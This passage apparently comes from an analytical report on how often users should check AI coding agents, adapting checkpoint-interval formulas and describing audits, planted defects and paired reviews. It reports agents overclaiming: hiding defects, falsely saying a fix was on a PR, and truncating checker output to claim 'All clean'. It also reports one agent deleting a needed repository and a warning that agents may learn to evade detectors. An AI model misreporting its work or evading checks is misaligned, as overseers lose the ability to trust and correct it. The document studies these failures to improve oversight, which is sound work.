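The formula assumes that rework grows steadily with a defect's age. If rework instead compounds at the default rate of 0.5% per step, the average damage has no limit once the interval exceeds about 45 steps for the overclaiming agent or 323 for the candid one. The 52 steps in the table exceed the overclaiming agent's limit. A user should take the formula's interval or the compounding limit, whichever is shorter, and stay well below the compounding limit because average damage rises steeply near it.

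### Young's rule for long computations

Engineers who ran long jobs on unreliable computers faced a similar problem. They saved the state of a job periodically so that a crash would not send it back to the beginning, but saving also took time. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the best time between saves:

√(2 × time to save × mean time between failures).

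Young's example was an IBM installation where a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, so his rule gives a save every 21 minutes. Our formula reduces to the same rule when each check catches every defect. The mean number of steps between defects, 1/*p*, replaces the mean time between failures, and *R*/*w* replaces the time to save. Engineers have used Young's rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

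Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) extended his rule to errors that corrupt data without stopping the program. It showed that a delay in detection increases the time lost to each error but leaves the best interval unchanged, provided the delay doesn't depend on the interval. This corrected an earlier formula in which delays lengthened the interval. But a defect that an agent's report conceals stays hidden for a number of checkpoints rather than a number of hours, so checking more often shortens the delay. This is why overclaiming reduces the best interval from 155 steps to 52.

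Aupy and colleagues also recommend verifying the state immediately before each save, so that developers always have a sound version to return to. Version control keeps every state of a program but doesn't show which ones were sound. A developer can get the same benefit by labelling each version that passes inspection.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a square-root rule on a language model. They gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and it got about 4.9% of steps wrong. After a failed check, the model redid everything since the last successful one. The researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls, and predicted that the lowest totals among the intervals they tried would come from checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. The measurements agreed in all three cases. The rule seems fairly robust, because it held even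 though errors were much more common at some points in the chains than at others, which the theory ignores. However, a program did the checking and never made a mistake, which no reviewer of a large code change can promise.

Zhao and colleagues also show that checking after every step is best if the time a check takes is purely proportional to the work it covers. In our formula, any part of *R* that grows in proportion to *k* adds the same time per step at every interval, so only the fixed part affects which interval is best. If 45 of the 60 minutes are spent reading code, and that time would shrink with the amount of code, the fixed part is 15 minutes. The best intervals are then half as long, at 77 steps if every defect is caught and 26 for the overclaiming agent's summaries.

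### Better models need proportionally more checks

Because of the square root, halving the defect rate makes the best interval between checks only 1.4 times as long. If the task horizon also doubles, a user who delegates jobs as long as the horizon has to check more times per job.

Suppose the horizon grows tenfold in a year, from 12 hours to 120, while *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%. A job as long as the horizon then grows from 450 steps to 4,500. With the overclaiming agent, the best interval grows from 52 steps to 163, so the number of checks per job rises from about 9 to 28. The user gets ten times as much work with about three times as many checks. But a user who keeps checking nine times per job will go 500 steps between checks, about three times the best interval.

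Some steps also deserve their own check. If a fault in a database schema causes ten times as much rework per step as an ordinary defect, the best interval between checks on schema work is about a third as long as usual. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduling model that gives each step its own chance of error and schedules more frequent checks where errors are more likely.

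### Checking more often or checking better

The best interval for the overclaiming agent's summaries still takes 2.3 minutes per step. Checking more often takes more time, so reducing the total further would require quicker checks, a lower defect rate or a higher catch rate.

If an automatic claim checker exposed 87% of the defects that the overclaiming agent's report hides, only about 10% of defects would escape a checkpoint, the best interval would rise from 52 steps to about 140, and the overhead would fall to 0.9 minutes per step. This is optimistic, because 87% is the share of unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues' detector found, not the share of defects. If an agent never tried an unusual input and never said that it had, the detector has no claim to flag. With the earlier estimate that such a detector would lower *c* only to about 0.42, the best interval is 99 steps and the overhead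 is 1.2 minutes per step.

In one case from the same study, an agent reported that a list had infinite scroll, but the saved code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The detector caught the mismatch, while the same model without special guidance did not. About one in eleven of the detector's alarms was false. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it. With roughly one alarm per report, false alarms add little to *R* even if each takes 15 minutes to dismiss. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it, so its accuracy could fall over time.

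*Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) studied the same choice for supercomputers, where detectors differ in overhead, the share of errors they find and the share of their alarms that are real. For coding agents, the best comparison is *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 ways of organising automatic checks with seven coding models. Left alone, the agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2–13.6% of the turns in which they edited files.

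Some designs reminded the agent to check its own work more often. In others, a separate model examined the finished work in a fresh context and returned its findings for repair. These are the average gains in the percentage of tasks solved:

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 points | −0.3 to 3.6 points |
| Agent has to recheck before finishing | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points |
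| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |

Separate review raised costs by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench. Designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised costs by about half or more on both. In this study, better checks therefore helped more than frequent ones, at modest extra cost. The study counted solved tasks and did not measure whether reports became more honest, so its gains are best read as a lower *p*.

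A reviewer might do better without reading the agent's claims first. Zhang and colleagues compared reviews guided only by the task with reviews that also tested the agent's claims. The task-only reviews did better in three of four comparisons, by only one or two points, and worse in the fourth.

Checks can also do damage. In one run, an agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a deployment script that the task needed, and the agent failed, though it had passed the same task without the instruction to verify.

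### Inspecting at random

A user who can't inspect the work at every checkpoint can inspect it at a random sample of them. Suppose reading a report takes 10 minutes, inspecting the work takes another 50, and an inspection finds 60% of the defects present. Reading the overclaiming agent's reports alone gives a catch rate of 0.2, and also inspecting the work at a quarter of the checkpoints raises it to 0.32.

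The value of this depends on whether defects left out of earlier reports appear in later ones. The table compares the case where a defect has a fresh chance of appearing in every report with the earlier middle case, where half of the defects missing from a first report never appear in any report. Costs are in minutes per step.

| Checkpoints inspected | Catch rate at first check | Best interval and cost, fresh chance each time | Best interval and cost, half never disclosed |
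|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 21 steps, 0.95 | No limit on cost |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 41 steps, 1.09 | 36 steps, 1.26 |
| Half | 0.44 | 63 steps, 1.11 | 60 steps, 1.17 |
| All | 0.68 | 111 steps, 1.08 | 110 steps, 1.09 |

If every report gives old defects another chance to be noticed, reading many short reports leads to the lowest total loss, but only by about 12%. If some defects never appear in a report, the loss under the same policy grows without limit for as long as people build on the code. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, so some inspection is a worthwhile precaution that adds little loss even if it proves unnecessary, and how often it happens matters much less than doing it at all.

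The inspections have to cover old work as well as new. If a user checks only the changes since the last checkpoint, they have just one chance to find each defect, and the exposure formula no longer applies. Drawing files at random from everything the agent has changed on the project is better, and it also keeps the user from checking only what is highlighted in the report.

### Auditing clean reports

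Random inspection also provides the data for estimating how often a clean report, one that discloses no defect, is false. Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely rather than on suspicion. A team could run an audit as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a defect before looking at any work.
2. List all the clean reports from a recent period and draw a random sample.
3. Give each sampled job to someone who didn't supervise it, along with the original request and the exact version of the code that the agent delivered.
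4. Have that person test the work against the request before reading the report, then compare the report with the agent's records.
5. Record each defect, whether the records already gave a sign of it, and how many steps it had been in the code.

Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an error prevents arguments later. In an early study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants found it hard to say whether this was an error.

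The evidence also needs to match the delivered version. One agent in the collection that Yang and colleagues analyzed said that a fix was "already on that PR," but the pull request (PR) had been merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix. Another agent cut a code checker's output to a line giving the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean." That line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

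Small samples give wide ranges. If 37% of 50 sampled reports are false, the 95% interval for the true share is

0.37 ± 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 50),

or roughly 24% to 50%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many reports. A perfect result is also weaker than it looks. If 10% of all clean reports were false, a random sample of 30 would still contain no false ones about 4% of the time, so finding none among 30 rules out only rates above about 10%.

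To turn this share into an overclaim rate, the team also has to count the reports that did disclose a defect. Suppose 150 of 200 reports are clean and 50 disclose a defect. If 37% of the clean ones are false, about 56 jobs have a defect that the report hides. The overclaim rate per job is then 56 / (56 + 50), or 0.53, with a sampling interval of 0.42 to 0.60. This assumes that reports disclosing a defect hide no others, so it probably understates the rate.

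It also assumes that the auditors find every defect. If they notice only 60% of the defective jobs, the true number is about 93 rather than 56, and the overclaim rate is 0.65. Auditors therefore need to estimate what share of defective jobs they miss.

### Planted defects and second reviewers

A team can estimate how many defects an inspection catches by planting known faults in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20, the estimated success rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 80%. If the reviewer also finds nine real defects, the code probably contains about 15 real defects in total.

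This estimate is too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. A reversed comparison sign stands out more than a missing requirement or a wrong assumption about time zones. Real defects that earlier reviews missed are better to plant. Reviewers may also look harder when they know the code contains planted faults, so the team should mix these reviews with ordinary ones. The faults have to stay in a separate copy of the code that nobody can merge by accident.

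The second method needs no planted faults. Two people review the same work without talking to each other. Suppose that one finds eight defects and the other finds six, with four in common. The second reviewer found half of what the first one found, so six is probably about half of the total:

total defects ≈ 8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together they found ten different defects, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations from the number of animals they catch twice. It is imprecise with such small numbers. Three defects in common would have given an estimate of 16, and five would have given about 10.

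The method assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose there are ten easy defects and ten hard ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds nine defects, 6.5 of which the other also finds, so the estimate comes to about 12 instead of 20. Two copies of the same model would probably do even worse, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A human paired with a model, or two people with different specialities, should give a better estimate. If the reviewers divide the files between them, they find few of the same defects and the estimate is too high.

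Planted faults and paired reviews thus both usually underestimate the number of hidden defects. If their estimates differ, the higher one is safer for setting the interval between checks.

### Signs that the interval is too long

A team can also judge the interval from its own time records. At the best interval, checking and rework take the same amount of time. Aupy and colleagues note the same property for saved computations. If developers spend three hours a week reviewing an agent's work and nine hours redoing it, the interval is about 1.7 times (√3) as long as it should be. The comparison should count only the fixed part of each check and only the rework that comes from a defect's age, because even a defect caught immediately would take time to fix. The records leave out rework on defects that nobody has found yet, so the true imbalance is probably larger.

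The age of defects gives a direct estimate of the catch rate. Version control shows when each faulty line entered the code, and the exposure formula can be turned around:

catch rate = 1 / (mean age / *k* + 1/2).

If the user checks every 50 steps and the defects found are 225 steps old on average, their average age is 4.5 check intervals and the catch rate is 1 / (4.5 + 0.5), or 0.2. On a young project, this estimate is too high because the oldest hidden defects haven't been found yet.

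Other signs that defects are building up require no calculation. Customers or later agents may find more defects than reviewers find at checkpoints. Fixes may involve many more files than the change that caused the fault, which suggests that other work has been built on the fault. Reviewers may approve larger changes in the same time and with fewer comments. Any of these signs could have another cause, but a longer interval between checks is hard to justify while they persist.

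### What an interruption costs

The main objection to frequent checks is that they interrupt people and agents. A user who returns to a job after two hours has to remember what it was for and then get back into other work. The time this takes belongs in *R*. Even if it doubles *R* from 60 minutes to 120, the best interval for the overclaiming agent's summaries rises only from 52 steps to 73.

There is some evidence that checks partway through a task save time overall. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants checked either only at the end or also at points the scheduling model chose. The extra checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Each check was 38% shorter because participants had to consider only the latest steps.

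Extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This fits the exposure model, since an early error has more steps after it to redo. Of the participants, 81% preferred the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that checks had disrupted their flow. But the tasks took only a few minutes, participants had no other work to return to, and most errors were visible on the screen. A developer called away from another project several times a day might answer differently.

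During a check, the agent can pause with its conversation intact or keep working while the user examines a copy. In the running example, the agent takes 150 steps an hour, so if it keeps working during an hour-long review, each defect the user finds stays in place for another 150 steps. If every defect is caught at the next check, this adds 0.75 minutes of rework per step and nearly doubles the total time spent on checking and rework. Pausing is usually better when later work depends heavily on what the user is checking.

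The objection is more serious when each check ends one agent's session and a fresh agent takes over. Under the falling-hazard model, agents are most likely to fail early in a task, so every restart would bring back the period of highest risk. With a 12-hour horizon and a κ of 0.6, one agent has a 58% chance of completing an eight-hour job, while four fresh agents that each do two hours of it have only a 39% chance of all succeeding.

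That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the falling hazard may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. If the hazard is constant, one agent and four agents have the same 63% chance.

A fresh agent can still make mistakes because it lacks information. Suppose each restart introduces an average of 0.1 extra defects. Halving the interval doubles the number of these defects per step, but each one stays for half as long, so the rework caused by their age is the same per step at every interval. Only the basic work of fixing them decreases with fewer restarts. At 30 minutes per fix, that work raises *R* from 60 to 63 minutes, which hardly changes the best interval. The extra defects add to the work of delegating, but they are a weak reason to check less often.

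A false claim in the handover notes can mislead a new agent from its first step. Yang and colleagues suggest that these notes list established results with their evidence, with a separate list of checks still to be done. A user who plans to restart an agent should therefore inspect the notes first, even if they have no time to inspect the code.
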